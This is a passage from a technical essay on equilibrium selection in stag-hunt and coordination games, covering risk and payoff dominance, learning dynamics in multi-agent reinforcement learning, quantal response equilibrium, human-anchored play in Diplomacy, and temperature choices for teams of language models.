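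Even so, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, and so recommended stag. Van Damme and Carlsson report that the two knew the justification for this ranking was questionable. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi instead measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimated from this a "theoretical probability" that each equilibrium will emerge, and chose the equilibrium with the highest probability as the solution. Later writers describe this as a reversal of the original ranking that made risk dominance the deciding criterion.

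People in laboratories don't reliably follow either rule. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments from 1990 in which subjects often failed to coordinate on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which could mean that people prefer safety. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a result that is harder to explain. In one game, a single equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose its strategy. Both criteria select the same equilibrium in such a game, so neither Harsanyi and Selten's original ranking of them nor the reverse can account for the other half.

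### Rare mistakes in a population

Two other lines of research derive risk dominance rather than assume it. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, studied populations of players who usually choose the best response to what others have been doing but occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs, and everyone hunts stag. If about 25 of them switch to hare by mistake at the same time, the share hunting stag falls below 3/4. Hare then becomes the best response, and the rest follow. To get from hare back to stag, about 75 hunters have to make a mistake at once. As mistakes become rarer, the switch back to stag becomes far less likely than the switch to hare, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. An equilibrium is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not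 shrink to zero as the rate of mistakes goes to zero.

The long-run outcome can take extremely long to arrive. If each hunter errs 1% of the time, a round with 25 simultaneous mistakes happens about once in 10²⁷ rounds. A population that started out hunting stag would in practice keep doing so, and we can infer little from the limit about where a training run of ordinary length will end.

The result also depends on how players learn. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) showed that when players imitate successful players instead of calculating a best response, they can reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that in games with more than two actions, even an action that no equilibrium uses can affect which equilibrium the players reach.

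### Slight doubts about the payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme's argument doesn't depend on mistakes or a long history. Suppose the hunters aren't quite sure what a hare is worth, and each makes a private estimate with a small error. They think the value could be above 4 or below 0, though perhaps this is very unlikely. Whatever the other hunter does, hare is the better choice above 4 and stag is the better choice below 0.

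If a hunter's estimate is exactly 4, the other hunter's estimate is higher with probability of about one half, and anyone with a higher estimate hunts hare. Stag is therefore worth at most 2 to this hunter, who should hunt hare as well. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates, down to 2. Similarly, a hunter who estimates the value at 0 expects the other to hunt stag at least half the time, so stag is worth at least 2 and this hunter should choose it. That reasoning extends to successively higher estimates, up to 2. So hunters choose stag when they think a hare is worth less than 2 and hare when they think it is worth more. With a true value of 3, both hunt hare, however small the errors are.

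Van Damme and Carlsson report that this kind of uncertainty supports risk dominance in all games with two players and two actions. With three or more players, the theories can select different equilibria. For a hunt in which stag yields 4 only if every hunter takes part, the table gives the value of a hare above which each theory selects hare. The figures for two theories follow from formulas in the paper, and the last row extends the argument about estimates to three hunters.

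| Theory | Two hunters | Three hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product of deviation losses | 2 | 2 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 2 | 1.53 |
| Slight uncertainty about payoffs | 2 | 1.33 |

The product of losses gives the same answer for any number of hunters. Van Damme and Carlsson find this counterintuitive, because a hunt that needs everybody becomes riskier as the group grows. In Harsanyi and Selten's version, the observer predicts each hunter's choice separately, so with three hunters, the chance that both of the others hunt stag is the square of the chance that one does. Under uncertainty about payoffs, a hunter at the cutoff thinks their own estimate of the hare's value is equally likely to be the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three. The other two both hunt stag only if both of their estimates are lower, which has probability 1/3. If a hare is worth 1.4, Harsanyi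 and Selten's criterion selects stag and the uncertainty argument selects hare. Van Damme and Carlsson add that different forms of payoff uncertainty can give very different results.

*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extends the argument to games with more actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player does best by playing their part whenever they believe the others will play theirs with probability at least p. In the stag hunt, hare meets this condition at p = 1/4 and stag only at 3/4. The belief potential is a property of the players' information that roughly measures how far a doubt spreads as they reason about one another's beliefs. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only one to survive. This condition is sufficient, but some games have no equilibrium that meets it, such as a choice among three equally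 good meeting places, where the payoffs favour none of them.

### Why gradient learning tends towards hare

Reinforcement learning agents can settle on hare for a similar reason, though they don't reason about each other's doubts. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) explains that policies are usually close to uniform when training starts. An agent whose partner hunts stag half the time earns more from hare, so its policy moves towards hare. This lowers the partner's expected reward from stag, so each agent's shift towards hare encourages the other's. An entropy bonus meant to encourage exploration can have the opposite effect in a stag hunt, because it keeps the policies close to uniform early in training, when that makes stag less rewarding than hare.

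Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient finds the better equilibrium. Let a be the payoff when both hunt stag, b the payoff for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, c the payoff for hunting stag alone and d the payoff when both hunt hare. Write a − b = ε(d − c), with ε between 0 and 1. If each agent's starting probability of hunting stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of reaching stag is at most

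(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

In this game, ε is 1/3 and the bound is 7/16, or about 44%, which is the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold of 3/4. If both start below it, both move towards hare from the first step onwards.

For this game, one can work out the exact figure. If agent i hunts stag with probability θᵢ, the gradient of each agent's payoff is four times the other's probability minus 3:

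dθ₁/dt = 4θ₂ − 3 and dθ₂/dt = 4θ₁ − 3.

The difference between θ₁ and θ₂ shrinks, while their sum moves away from 1.5. The agents therefore reach stag only if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, which happens for one eighth of all starting points. Agents that both start at one half always end at hare. This calculation assumes very small steps and no sampling noise, and a network with softmax outputs would follow a different path. It still shows how far the true chance can fall below the bound.

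Tang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, on four stag hunts with ten random seeds each. The reward was 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare alone, 1 for hunting hare together, and between −5 and −100 for hunting stag alone, depending on the game. The agents rarely learned to hunt stag together, and did so less often as the loss from hunting stag alone grew. These games are much riskier than the one above. With a loss of 5, a hunter must be at least 86% sure that the other will hunt stag for stag to be the better choice, and with a loss of 100, at least 99% sure. The experiment shows that a standard method can fail on a game with only four outcomes, but not how often it would fail on less risky games.

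### Changing the rewards during training

If the payoffs make stag hard to find, a developer can train the agents on other payoffs first. Tang and colleagues' reward randomization method draws several random sets of payoffs, trains a pair of agents on each, and then scores all the pairs on the original game. Some of the random games make hunting stag together easy to learn. Because hunting stag together is also an equilibrium of the original game, neither agent gains by abandoning it alone there. With payoffs drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one of N runs finds stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is 99.4% for ten runs.

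Here the developer, rather than the learning process, chooses stag by picking the pair with the highest score. This makes payoff dominance an explicit rule, applied after training to a varied set of candidates.

Peysakhovich and Lerer instead change what an agent values. A prosocial agent maximises a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's. With equal weights, when one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare, both value the outcome at 1.5, the average of the stag hunter's 0 and the hare hunter's 3. The confidence an agent needs that its partner will hunt stag before doing so itself then falls from 3/4 to 3/8. Repeating the earlier gradient calculation shows the effect.

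| | Starting points that lead to stag | Result from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents selfish | 12.5% | Hare |
| One prosocial agent | 38.3% | Hare |
| Two prosocial agents | 71.9% | Stag |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the share of starting points leading to stag grows with either agent's concern for the other. This matters when a developer controls only one of the agents, because the prosocial agent itself gets a higher payoff if the pair reaches stag. In their experiments with policy gradient, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two, a better result than one would expect from the table. But they used different payoffs, with 2 for a successful hunt, 1 for the safe action and a varying loss for hunting alone.

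Larger groups were harder to steer toward the best equilibrium. With five agents on a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with all the others, making the central agent prosocial could help a great deal. But even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help when every agent played with every other, or in a weak-link game, where each agent loses points for its own effort but the smallest effort in the group determines everyone's reward.

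### Changing the learning rule

Another approach keeps the rewards the same and changes how agents learn from them. In Christianos and colleagues' Pareto Actor-Critic, each agent evaluates its own actions as if the other agents will respond in the way that is best for it. The agent therefore values stag at 4 and hare at 3, whatever its partner is actually doing. This assumption suits the no-conflict games the method is meant for, because all agents in those games have the same favourite outcome.

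Christianos and colleagues trained agents on all 21 structurally different no-conflict games with two players, two actions and a strict ranking of outcomes. Pareto Actor-Critic found the best equilibrium in every game on all five seeds. Two standard methods, MAA2C and independent Q-learning, did not consistently find it in three of the games. Only six of the 21 games test the choice between equilibria, because the other 15 have just one.

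The three difficult games resemble the stag hunt in the order of their payoffs, but Christianos and colleagues replaced the payoffs with ranks from 1 to 4, which changes their sizes. In two of the games, the two equilibria then have equal products of deviation losses, and in the third, the better equilibrium has the larger product. The safe equilibrium is therefore not strictly risk-dominant in any of them. The failures show that standard methods are unreliable even when risk dominance doesn't favour the safe equilibrium, but they aren't evidence that the methods follow risk dominance.

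Another of their tests shows that payoff dominance can't select between equally good equilibria. In the Penalty game, two equilibria each give a reward of 10, and agents that aim for different ones get −100. Agents trained with Friends Q-learning, which also assumes that the partner will cooperate, sometimes reached one of the good equilibria and sometimes got −100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this because each agent gradually learns a policy from joint experience, which lets the pair settle on one of the two. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

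*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly that the learning rule can decide the outcome. In its framework, the critic estimates the value of every combination of actions in each situation. The actor treats these values as the payoffs of a small game and applies a learning rule from classical game theory. A developer can replace this rule without changing anything else.

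One experiment compared two learning rules on a two-stage stag hunt. The hunters had to choose stag at both stages to catch it, which paid 3.75 each, while hunting hare together paid 1 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning led the hunters to hare, and a rule by Marden and colleagues led them to stag.

In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and chooses by the softmax formula, with a noise level α that gradually falls. The rule favours the combination of actions with the highest potential. A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches alone. In the one-stage stag hunt, the potential can be set to 0 when the hunters choose differently. It is then 1 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare, the amounts a player gains by matching the other. At a fixed noise level, the long-run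 odds of both hunting hare over both hunting stag are exp(2/α), or about 55 to 1 at α = 0.5. As α falls to zero, the probability that both hunt hare approaches 1. Van Damme notes that a game's exact potential is unique apart from an added constant, which doesn't affect which combination the rule favours, but many games have no potential.

Marden and colleagues' rule gives each agent a mood, either content or discontented. A content agent repeats its last action but occasionally tries another, while a discontented agent acts at random. After any change, an agent is more likely to become content if its reward is high. The agents stay content longest when both hunt stag, so the process spends most of its time in that outcome.

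This rule maximises the total reward, but the result need not be an equilibrium. For example, it can select cooperation in a game where each player would gain by betraying the other. For cases where that is unacceptable, Zhang and colleagues describe a third rule that selects the best equilibrium in which no player randomises. All these guarantees concern the long run, and Zhang and colleagues don't establish how quickly the agents reach these outcomes. Each agent must also observe what the others do.

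An agent that will join a group with an established convention should learn that convention, even if another equilibrium would be better. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) found in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that adding a few samples of the group's behaviour to training could steer agents to the group's equilibrium, even when self-play alone rarely finds it.

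### Partners who don't do their part

The methods that reach stag do well when both agents keep hunting it. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, examine what happens when one of them doesn't. Their agents choose actions with some noise and are averse to risk, including the risk that a partner behaves unexpectedly. One common way to model risk aversion replaces the average of an uncertain payoff X with

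−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τX)],

where E denotes the average and a larger τ means more aversion. This gives bad outcomes extra weight. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the confidence needed to hunt stag becomes

(1 − e^(−3τ)) / (1 − e^(−4τ)).

It is 75% when τ is close to zero and about 97% at τ = 1. Risk aversion therefore makes hare the better choice for a wider range of beliefs.

Gonzales and colleagues trained two agents on a nine-by-nine grid, with hares near the starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent received 4 for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with a combined return of about 20 per episode, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with a return of about 60. The scale of τ is reversed in the experiments, so low values led to hare and high values to stag. Agents trained with two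 comparison methods that lack risk aversion also learned to hunt stag.

Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant outcome, but with the stated payoffs, the product of deviation losses is 4 for both equilibria, so neither is safer by that measure. The layout of the grid probably favors hare, because a trip to the corners takes longer and leaves more time for something to go wrong. The experiment used a single random seed, so it shows that the parameter can move agents from one equilibrium to the other but not how reliably it does so.

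They then disrupted the partner by replacing some of its chosen actions, at random, with a fixed one, such as moving in one direction. As disruptions became more frequent, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these results are shares of each team's undisturbed return, which was much lower for the hare hunters. A team that normally earns 60 would have to lose more than two thirds of that to do worse than a team that normally earns 20 and loses nothing.

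Risk aversion did less harm in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The degree of risk aversion made little difference to returns when agents played with their usual partners. When the program replaced the partner's action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while agents with less or no risk aversion kept less than 40%. Overcooked doesn't offer a safe, low-reward alternative like the hare, so the agents could become more robust without giving up a better equilibrium.

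In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, suppose the partner intends to hunt stag but fails to turn up with probability δ. Hunting stag then earns 4(1 − δ) on average, while hunting hare always earns 3, so hare has the higher average payoff only if the partner fails more than one time in four. If both agents are reliable but have learned to hunt hare, each gets 1 less per hunt than if they hunted stag. When failures are rarer than one in four, whether the safety of hare justifies its lower average payoff depends on how much weight a developer gives to the worst outcomes.

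## Which equilibrium do noisy responses lead to?

An entropy bonus keeps some probability on every action, so agents trained with one never settle completely on stag or hare, and each has to allow for its partner occasionally switching. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey described this kind of situation in 1995 with the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and correctly expects the others to do the same. They wanted to explain laboratory experiments in which people's choices didn't match any Nash equilibrium.

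In the most common version, the logit form, player i chooses action a with probability

πᵢ(a) = exp(uᵢ(a)/α) / Σ exp(uᵢ(b)/α),

where uᵢ(a) is the average payoff of action a given the other players' probabilities, and α is the amount of noise. Economists usually write λ for 1/α. When α is very large, all actions are about equally likely. As α approaches zero, players almost always choose a best response.

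One interpretation is that each player sees the payoffs with random errors and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow an extreme value distribution, this gives exactly the logit formula.

This softmax formula also gives player i's best policy when the other players' policies are fixed and player i receives an entropy bonus of strength α. A logit quantal response equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game with this bonus added to each player's payoff, whatever the developer's reason for adding it.

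### From pure noise to hare

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game, starting from pure noise and gradually reducing α traces a continuous path of equilibria to a single Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, let p be the probability that each hunter chooses stag. Stag earns 4p on average and hare earns 3, so the logit formula becomes

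ln[p/(1 − p)] = (4p − 3)/α.

When responses are pure noise, p is 1/2. Stag then earns 2, less than hare, so reducing the noise moves p below 1/2. This makes stag even less attractive. The path can never return to 1/2, because there the left side of the equation would be zero and the right side −1/α. It therefore ends at the only Nash equilibrium below 1/2, where both players hunt hare.

| Noise α | Probability of stag on the path |
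|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 |

Below α = 0.279, two more equilibria exist, both with p above 3/4. As the noise disappears, one approaches always hunting stag and the other approaches the mixed equilibrium at 3/4. Neither connects to the path from pure noise. Agents that already hunt stag reliably can keep doing so under a weak bonus, but agents that start with a strong bonus and follow the path as the bonus fades will end up hunting hare.

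### Replacing uniform noise with a reference policy

Suppose the developer uses a KL anchor of strength β instead, with a reference policy that hunts stag with probability s. The equation becomes

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[s/(1 − s)] + (4p − 3)/β.

Under a very strong anchor, p equals s. If s is below 3/4, hare earns more than stag when p equals s, so weakening the anchor moves p below s. p can't return to s at any finite β, because that would require 4s − 3 to be zero. The path must therefore end at hare, the only Nash equilibrium below s. If s is above 3/4, the same argument in reverse shows that the path ends at stag. If s is exactly 3/4, p = 3/4 solves the equation at every β.

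With the three proofs, a KL anchor preserves the reference policy's odds among correct answers. In the stag hunt, however, a reference policy that hunts stag 70% of the time leads to agents that never do, and one that hunts stag 80% of the time leads to agents that always do.

The change can also be sudden. When s is 0.74, the path doubles back, so several equilibria exist for a small range of β. As β falls below about 0.93, the upper part of the path ends, and the agents' probability of hunting stag drops from about 0.62 to 0.25.

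### Anchoring to human play in Diplomacy

A reference policy can also come from human behaviour. Researchers have tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe but need one another's support to make progress. All players move at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves.

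In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL, which gives each player a KL anchor to a network that imitates human players. They note that with a uniform reference, piKL leads to a quantal response equilibrium. The human reference therefore replaces uniform noise, as in the anchored stag hunt.

On each turn, the program takes up to 30 moves for each player, choosing those to which the imitation network assigns the highest probability. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program then simulates repeated play among these moves, with the anchor, and uses each player's average policy.

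Jacob and colleagues measured how well each version of the program predicted human moves in 226 games, and played each version against six copies of the imitation network in 700 games. With β = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With only a weak pull towards human play (β = 0.001), it scored about 5% better and predicted human moves about 6% better than search without an anchor.

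However, the anchor wasn't the main source of its strength. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL with β = 0.001 scored 32.9%, a similar search without an anchor scored 31.3%, and the imitation network alone scored 7.9%.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the anchor to self-play training. They argue that in games with cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people, even with unlimited computing power, because many conventions may work and people use only a few of them. For instance, an agent that invented its own language would be useless to an English speaker.

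Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players differ in how close they stay to the human reference. When it searches for a move, it models them with anchor strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the opening turn it plays with a strength of 0.0001 itself. In the stag hunt, such an agent would predict how often a human partner hunts stag and then play close to the best response. It would hunt stag nearly always if the predicted frequency was well above 3/4 and almost never if it was well below.

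Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. An even share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger anchors during self-play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
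| Diplodocus-Low | Wider range of anchors during self-play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to respond to imitated humans | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA, trained without human data, had earlier reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its training method could produce strong play when cooperation didn't matter.

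Starting from human play wasn't enough either. A program called DNVI began self-play with the imitation network but had no anchor to keep it close to human play, and it moved away during training, as DORA did. In a pool of programs, DNVI scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

For the same reason, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the human reference fixed throughout training in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A moving reference, like the one in R-NaD, could gradually move the agents away from human conventions.

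The tournament doesn't show how much of Diplodocus's success came from adopting human conventions, because training with human-like players also taught it to evaluate positions that such players reach. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

### Is the risk-dominant equilibrium always selected?

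In the stag hunt, uniform noise leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In 2005, the economist Theodore Turocy claimed that this was a general rule. In a doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, Zhang (2012) found a mistake in the proof. Turocy had assumed that the same equilibrium is safer for each player separately, which is a stronger condition than risk dominance. The claim is correct for symmetric coordination games with two players and two actions each, but it can fail when the players' payoffs differ.

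For example, suppose two scheduling agents have to pick the same day for a meeting between their clients. If they pick different days, both get nothing.

| | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Monday | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick Tuesday | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An agent that switches alone loses its whole payoff, so the products in the table are also the products of the deviation losses. Tuesday is therefore risk-dominant, and the path that starts from pure noise also ends at Tuesday.

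If the first agent's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the products become 30 and 40. Tuesday is still risk-dominant, but the path now ends at Monday. When α has fallen to about 7.2, the first agent picks Monday two thirds of the time. The second agent's payoffs are so small relative to the noise that it has barely favoured either day, and at this point the two days are equally good for it. As the noise falls further, the first agent picks Monday more often, so the second comes to favour Monday too.

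Zhang derives an approximate rule. Let q₁ and q₂ be how confident each agent must be that the other will pick Monday before picking it too. Here q₁ is 2/5 and q₂ is 2/3. Let c be the second agent's total payoff over the two days divided by the first agent's. The path leads to Monday if

(q₁ − 1/2) + √c (q₂ − 1/2) < 0.

With the original payoffs, c is 3/5 and the left side is about 0.029, which selects Tuesday. After the multiplication, c is 3/50 and the left side is about −0.059, which selects Monday. Risk dominance uses the same inequality without √c, so its selection doesn't depend on how much each agent has at stake. Under quantal response, the agent with more at stake has more influence, and in the limit as c approaches zero, only the first agent's payoffs count.

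Dividing an agent's noise level by ten has the same effect as multiplying its payoffs by ten, because the logit formula depends only on the ratio of payoffs to noise.

The rule can also fail in symmetric games with more than two actions. In Zhang's three-action example, two players who choose the same action get 6, 5 or 4 each, depending on the action. The action worth 6 is the best response whenever the other player chooses it at least half the time, and the action worth 4 is the best response to a player who chooses all three equally often. Yet the path from pure noise ends at the action worth 5.

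### Actions that nobody should take

Noise gives some probability to every action, including useless ones, which can affect which equilibrium the players reach. Zhang starts with a symmetric game in which X earns 5 against X and 2 against Y, while Y earns 1 against X and 4 against Y. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the path from pure noise leads to the one where both play X, which is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

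Zhang then adds a third action, Z. The table gives a player's payoff for each combination.

| | Other player chooses X | Other player chooses Y | Other player chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose X** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Choose Y** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Choose Z** | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Z is strictly dominated because Y earns more whatever the other player does, so no rational player would choose Z and it isn't part of any Nash equilibrium. But the path now leads to Y, where both players get 4 instead of 5.

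The reason is that Z earns more than X by

6π(Z) − 5π(X).

This is positive whenever Z is at least as likely as X. The two are equally likely under pure noise, so Z becomes more likely than X as the noise falls, and stays more likely while any noise remains. As the noise disappears, Z's probability goes to zero because Y always beats it. X is less likely than Z, so its probability goes to zero too, which leaves only Y. The effect is already large at moderate noise. At α = 2, X's probability on the path is 0.80 in the original game but only 0.19 once Z is available.

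Zhang proves that in every symmetric two-player game, adding some single dominated action can make the path lead to any given strict equilibrium in which both players choose the same action. An equilibrium is strict if a player who switches alone does worse. If AI agents on a team learn with uniform noise, giving them a useless tool could therefore change the convention they settle on, even if they eventually stop using the tool.

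A KL anchor can prevent this by making the useless action, Z, unlikely from the start. If the reference gives X and Y equal probability, and Z less than 2/7 as much as either, the path leads to X again, because Y gains too little from the rare appearances of Z to overtake X. This requires knowing in advance that Z is unimportant, either from the developer's judgment or from the data behind the reference.

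### The shape and amount of noise

The logit formula corresponds to one kind of noise. Harsanyi introduced another version in 1973, the logarithmic game, which replaces the entropy bonus with one proportional to ln x + ln(1 − x), where x is the probability that an agent picks Monday. Like entropy, this bonus is highest at an even split, but it falls without limit as either action's probability approaches zero.

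Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, report a simple rule for this version. The path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square-root payoffs. In the scheduling example, let Monday be worth a₁ to the first agent and b₁ to the second, and let Tuesday be worth a₂ and b₂. If m and n are the first and second agents' odds of picking Monday, then eliminating the noise level from the two equilibrium conditions gives

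a₁n + a₂/n − b₁m − b₂/m = a₁ + a₂ − b₁ − b₂.

Pure noise corresponds to m = n = 1, which satisfies this equation. The path switches between Monday and Tuesday at payoffs for which the curve crosses itself. This happens at n = √(a₂/a₁) and m = √(b₂/b₁), and substituting these values gives

(√a₁ − √a₂)² = (√b₁ − √b₂)².

When the agents prefer different days, this means that √a₁ + √b₁ equals √a₂ + √b₂. If we multiply the first agent's payoffs by ten, the sums are √30 + √1 = 6.48 for Monday and √20 + √2 = 5.89 for Tuesday. The rule selects Monday, as logit noise does. Risk dominance still selects Tuesday because it compares the products of the two agents' payoffs, which are 30 for Monday and 40 for Tuesday.

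Logit and logarithmic noise sometimes disagree. Suppose Monday is worth 71 to the first agent and 2.5 to the second, and Tuesday is worth 29 to the first and 22.5 to the second. The square roots add up to 10.01 for Monday and 10.13 for Tuesday, so logarithmic noise leads to Tuesday. Logit noise leads to Monday instead. But this example is close to the boundary between the two outcomes. Zhang compared six kinds of noise and found the boundary in nearly the same place for all of them, so relative payoffs usually matter much more than the shape of the noise.

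The amount of noise left at the end of training can matter more. Zhang analyses a game in which one player can contribute to another's benefit at a cost of 1, and the other can pay 1 to fine the first for not contributing. With a fine of 5, the path ends with the first player always contributing. With a fine of 4, it ends with the first player never contributing. But at noise levels between about 0.5 and 0.67, that player contributes around 70% of the time. With the smaller fine, a developer who kept an entropy bonus of 0.6 would therefore see mostly cooperation, while one who gradually removed the bonus would see none.

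### Choosing temperatures for teams of language models

In *DICE* (June 2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues use quantal response equilibrium to coordinate teams of language models. They argue that these teams are often unstable because their members follow different conventions. For example, one model might divide a problem into parts while another starts a debate. Either approach could work if the whole team followed it, but mixing them doesn't.

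DICE gives each agent an entropy bonus whose strength, or temperature, can differ between agents and situations. If the bonuses are strong enough, only one equilibrium remains. The condition is

α_min > L_c,

where α_min is the lowest temperature and L_c measures how strongly changes in some agents' policies can affect the others' incentives. With further assumptions about the smoothness of the problem, Xie and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their learning rule converges quickly to this equilibrium.

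They illustrate the effect with a game in which two agents get 1 if both choose Left, 0.7 if both choose Right, and 0 otherwise. A general bound guarantees a single equilibrium above a temperature of 0.425, but they calculate that 0.261 is enough. The remaining equilibrium favours Left, which is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so the example doesn't show what the method does when those criteria conflict.

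In the stag hunt, only one equilibrium exists at temperatures above 0.279. Just above that level, each agent hunts stag about 0.002% of the time. The agents no longer disagree about what to hunt, but they settle on hare, the worse option.

Xie and colleagues tested two versions on eleven benchmarks covering reasoning, planning, information gathering and coordination games. DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged and learns which text-generation settings to use. DICE-FT also trains the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC outperformed the best comparable prompting methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and DICE-FT outperformed comparable multi-agent training methods by 8.5 points. In Hanabi, DICE-FT with 32-billion-parameter models scored 22.8, compared with 17.3 for ordinary multi-agent training at that size.

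Part of DICE-PC's gain comes from making several attempts and selecting the best. A comparison on the same six benchmarks separates the two effects.

| Average accuracy | One attempt | Several attempts with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

Compared with three agents using fixed settings, learned coordination adds 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with several.

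It is also unclear whether most of the teams satisfied the uniqueness condition. Estimating L_c for large language models takes too much computation, so Xie and colleagues checked the condition directly only in a text version of Hanabi, where they trained a small decision-making component. They report that α_min exceeded L_c by 0.074. That margin is larger than 0.01, the lower of DICE's two default temperatures, so the estimate of L_c must have been negative unless these agents used higher temperatures. On the other large benchmarks, Xie and colleagues monitored how far the policies moved during training. They acknowledge that this can't prove there is only one equilibrium.

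The Hanabi experiments still suggest that the entropy bonus is useful. The default system scored 18.7, compared with 17.1 when all temperatures were equal and 14.3 without the bonus. But more stability didn't always mean better play, since multiplying the temperatures by four increased the margin in the uniqueness condition to 0.118 and lowered the score to 15.4. On planning tasks with many constraints, the agents typically failed by following consistent but poor conventions, such as making plans that met common-sense requirements but broke a hard constraint.

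The temperatures also affect whose preferences count. In the original scheduling game, the first agent prefers Monday and the second prefers Tuesday. The table shows the equilibrium when one agent has a temperature of 0.5 and the other has 5. Each pair of temperatures gives exactly one equilibrium.

| Temperatures (first agent, second agent) | First agent picks Monday | Second agent picks Monday |
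|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 5 | 76% | 51% |
| 5, 0.5 | 46% | 22% |

Either choice of temperatures solves the problem of multiple equilibria, but each favours the day that the low-temperature agent prefers. DICE-FT chooses between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01 according to how uncertain a reference model is about the next token. This probably has little effect on whose preferences count in Xie and colleagues' benchmarks, where the agents share a goal. But if the agents represented different clients, the rule could give one client more influence simply because its agent's text was easier to predict.

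## Does anything of moral weight turn on a tie?

In the scheduling game, the choice of temperatures favoured one client over the other. One could object that most ties are nothing like this. If two policies score equally on the objective, choosing either loses nothing the objective measures, so any tie-breaker will do. Developers would also never finish if they had to justify every such choice, because almost anything a language model writes has countless alternatives that are just as good.

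The objection is right about interchangeable phrasings. One version of the induction proof might say that the sum "is" n(n + 1)/2 and another that it "equals" that. No reader is worse off with either, and it wouldn't matter if every model used the same one. The choice among equilibrium bluffing rates in Kuhn poker doesn't matter either when the opponent plays perfectly, since every equilibrium has the same value.

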